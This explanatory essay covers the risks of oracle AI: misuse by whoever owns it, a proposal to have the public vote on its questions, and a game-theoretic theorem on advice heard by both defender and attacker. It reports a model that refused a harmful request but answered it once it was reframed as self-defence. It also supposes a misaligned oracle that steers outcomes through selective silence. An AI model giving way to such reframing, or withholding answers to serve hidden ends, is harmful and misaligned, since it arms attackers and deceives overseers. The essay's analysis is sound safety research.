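Even if the oracle stays in its box, answers truthfully and has no goals, and only people act on what it says, its owners would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. A government could ask which of its critics is most likely to organise a successful protest, and a company could ask what would ruin its main competitor, and both questions would be more dangerous if the answers were truthful.

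LawZero's safety case leaves out misuse of this kind. In Wiblin's highlights, Bengio says that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship is probably more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. He wants an agreement under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and promise not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. Countries would find such a promise hard to verify, because using an oracle leaves few traces, unlike building a missile site, which a rival's satellites can photograph.

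Some answers, such as how to make a virus more contagious, are dangerous no matter who owns the oracle. Even a well-meaning owner may get such an answer by accident, for example by asking which virus mutations a vaccine should protect against.

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that operators publish the questions and let people vote on them. This would make it much harder to use the oracle for private advantage, since few owners would openly ask how to stay in power forever. Voting would protect less well against dangerous knowledge, because voters can't foresee what an answer will contain. A majority could also vote for a question whose answer would harm a minority. Someone other than the owner would have to control access to the oracle, or the owner could ask questions in secret.

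Publishing the answers as well would let everyone share the benefit, which seems fairer still, but it would also make the answers available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

### When both sides hear the advice

Mattsson and colleagues begin with a simple example of this problem. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then said that a coworker might be trying to make them unhappy, and asked what tactics to expect. It gave them a list that would be just as useful to someone who wanted to make a coworker unhappy.

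Perhaps a cleverer answer would help only the victim. To find out whether one always exists, the researchers modelled the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A table A gives the defender's payoff for every pair of moves. Each side chooses its moves at random, the defender with probabilities p and the attacker with probabilities q. The best result that the defender can guarantee is

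max over p of min over q of pᵀAq.

Suppose that each night a guard protects either a bank or a museum, and a thief attacks one of them. Robbing the bank unguarded costs £3 million, robbing the museum unguarded costs £1 million, and an attack on a guarded building costs nothing. The guard does best to protect the bank on a random three nights in four. The expected loss is then £0.75 million whether the thief attacks the bank (0.25 × £3 million) or the museum (0.75 × £1 million).

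Suppose an oracle publishes this strategy. The thief can see that both buildings are worth attacking. To find his own best strategy, he looks for the probability q of attacking the bank that makes the guard's two choices equally bad:

3q = 1 − q, so q = 0.25.

Anyone could solve this game without an oracle, but in a game with thousands of possible moves, the hard part is finding out which ones belong in the mixture. The attacker can learn this for both sides from the defender's published strategy, and then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which is much easier.

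The theorem states that the following three things can't all be true:

- The AI gives the defender enough information to work out the best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his best strategy.
- The advice, and everything needed to interpret it, is available to both sides.

Any two of them are possible together. The AI can advise the defender privately, publish its advice and help both sides, or say nothing.

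The proof assumes that the two sides play once, that their interests are completely opposed, and that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It also excludes certain games with exact ties, which almost never arise by chance. The result matters only if the attacker couldn't have found his strategy unaided, and that depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about how hard such problems are.

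"Helping the attacker" here means only that the thief's new strategy guarantees him an average gain of at least £0.75 million a night against any guard, including those who never read the advice. The strategy doesn't hurt a guard who follows the advice, because that guard loses £0.75 million a night on average whichever building the thief attacks. The theorem therefore doesn't show that defenders would be better off without public advice.

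A second model concerns facts instead of calculations. A treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and the defender and the attacker each choose one place to search. If only one of them chooses correctly, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise each gets half. The defender's expected share is as follows:

| Who hears where the treasure is | Defender's expected share |
|---|---|
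| Nobody | 1/2 |
| Only the defender | 3/4 |
| Both | 1/2 |

With private advice, the defender always searches the right place. Half the time the attacker guesses right too and they split the treasure, and half the time the defender gets all of it, so the expected share is

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

When both hear the advice, they go to the right place and split the treasure every time, so the defender does no better than with no oracle.

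Public advice can be useful because an oracle can choose which facts to publish. Mattsson and colleagues give a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the oracle always announces the situation, each side wins half the time. If it announces only the two that favour the defender, the defender wins both of those and half of the others, or three-quarters overall. A misaligned oracle could steer events the same way by replying "undetermined" to selected questions, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was staying silent to protect people or to serve its own ends.

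Silence can also give information away. In another of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker chooses a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. Now add an AI that can publicly prove that the defender is strong, and does so whenever this helps. A strong defender then escapes attack and gets 3. But the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The average is

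½ × 3 + ½ × (−10) = −3.5,

so the defender would have been better off without a well-informed ally. Binding the AI in advance to say nothing on the subject would restore the payoff of 2.

The most direct way around the theorem is to stop giving everyone the same advice. Developers already limit early access to some of their strongest models to approved organisations. An oracle could also encrypt its answer so that only a known defender can read it, or ask questions that a genuine victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would. An attacker can pretend to be a defender as long as the advice seems worth the effort, so the screening has to be hard to fool. Screening also gives somebody the power to decide who counts as a defender, and the oracle's owner is likely to want that power.
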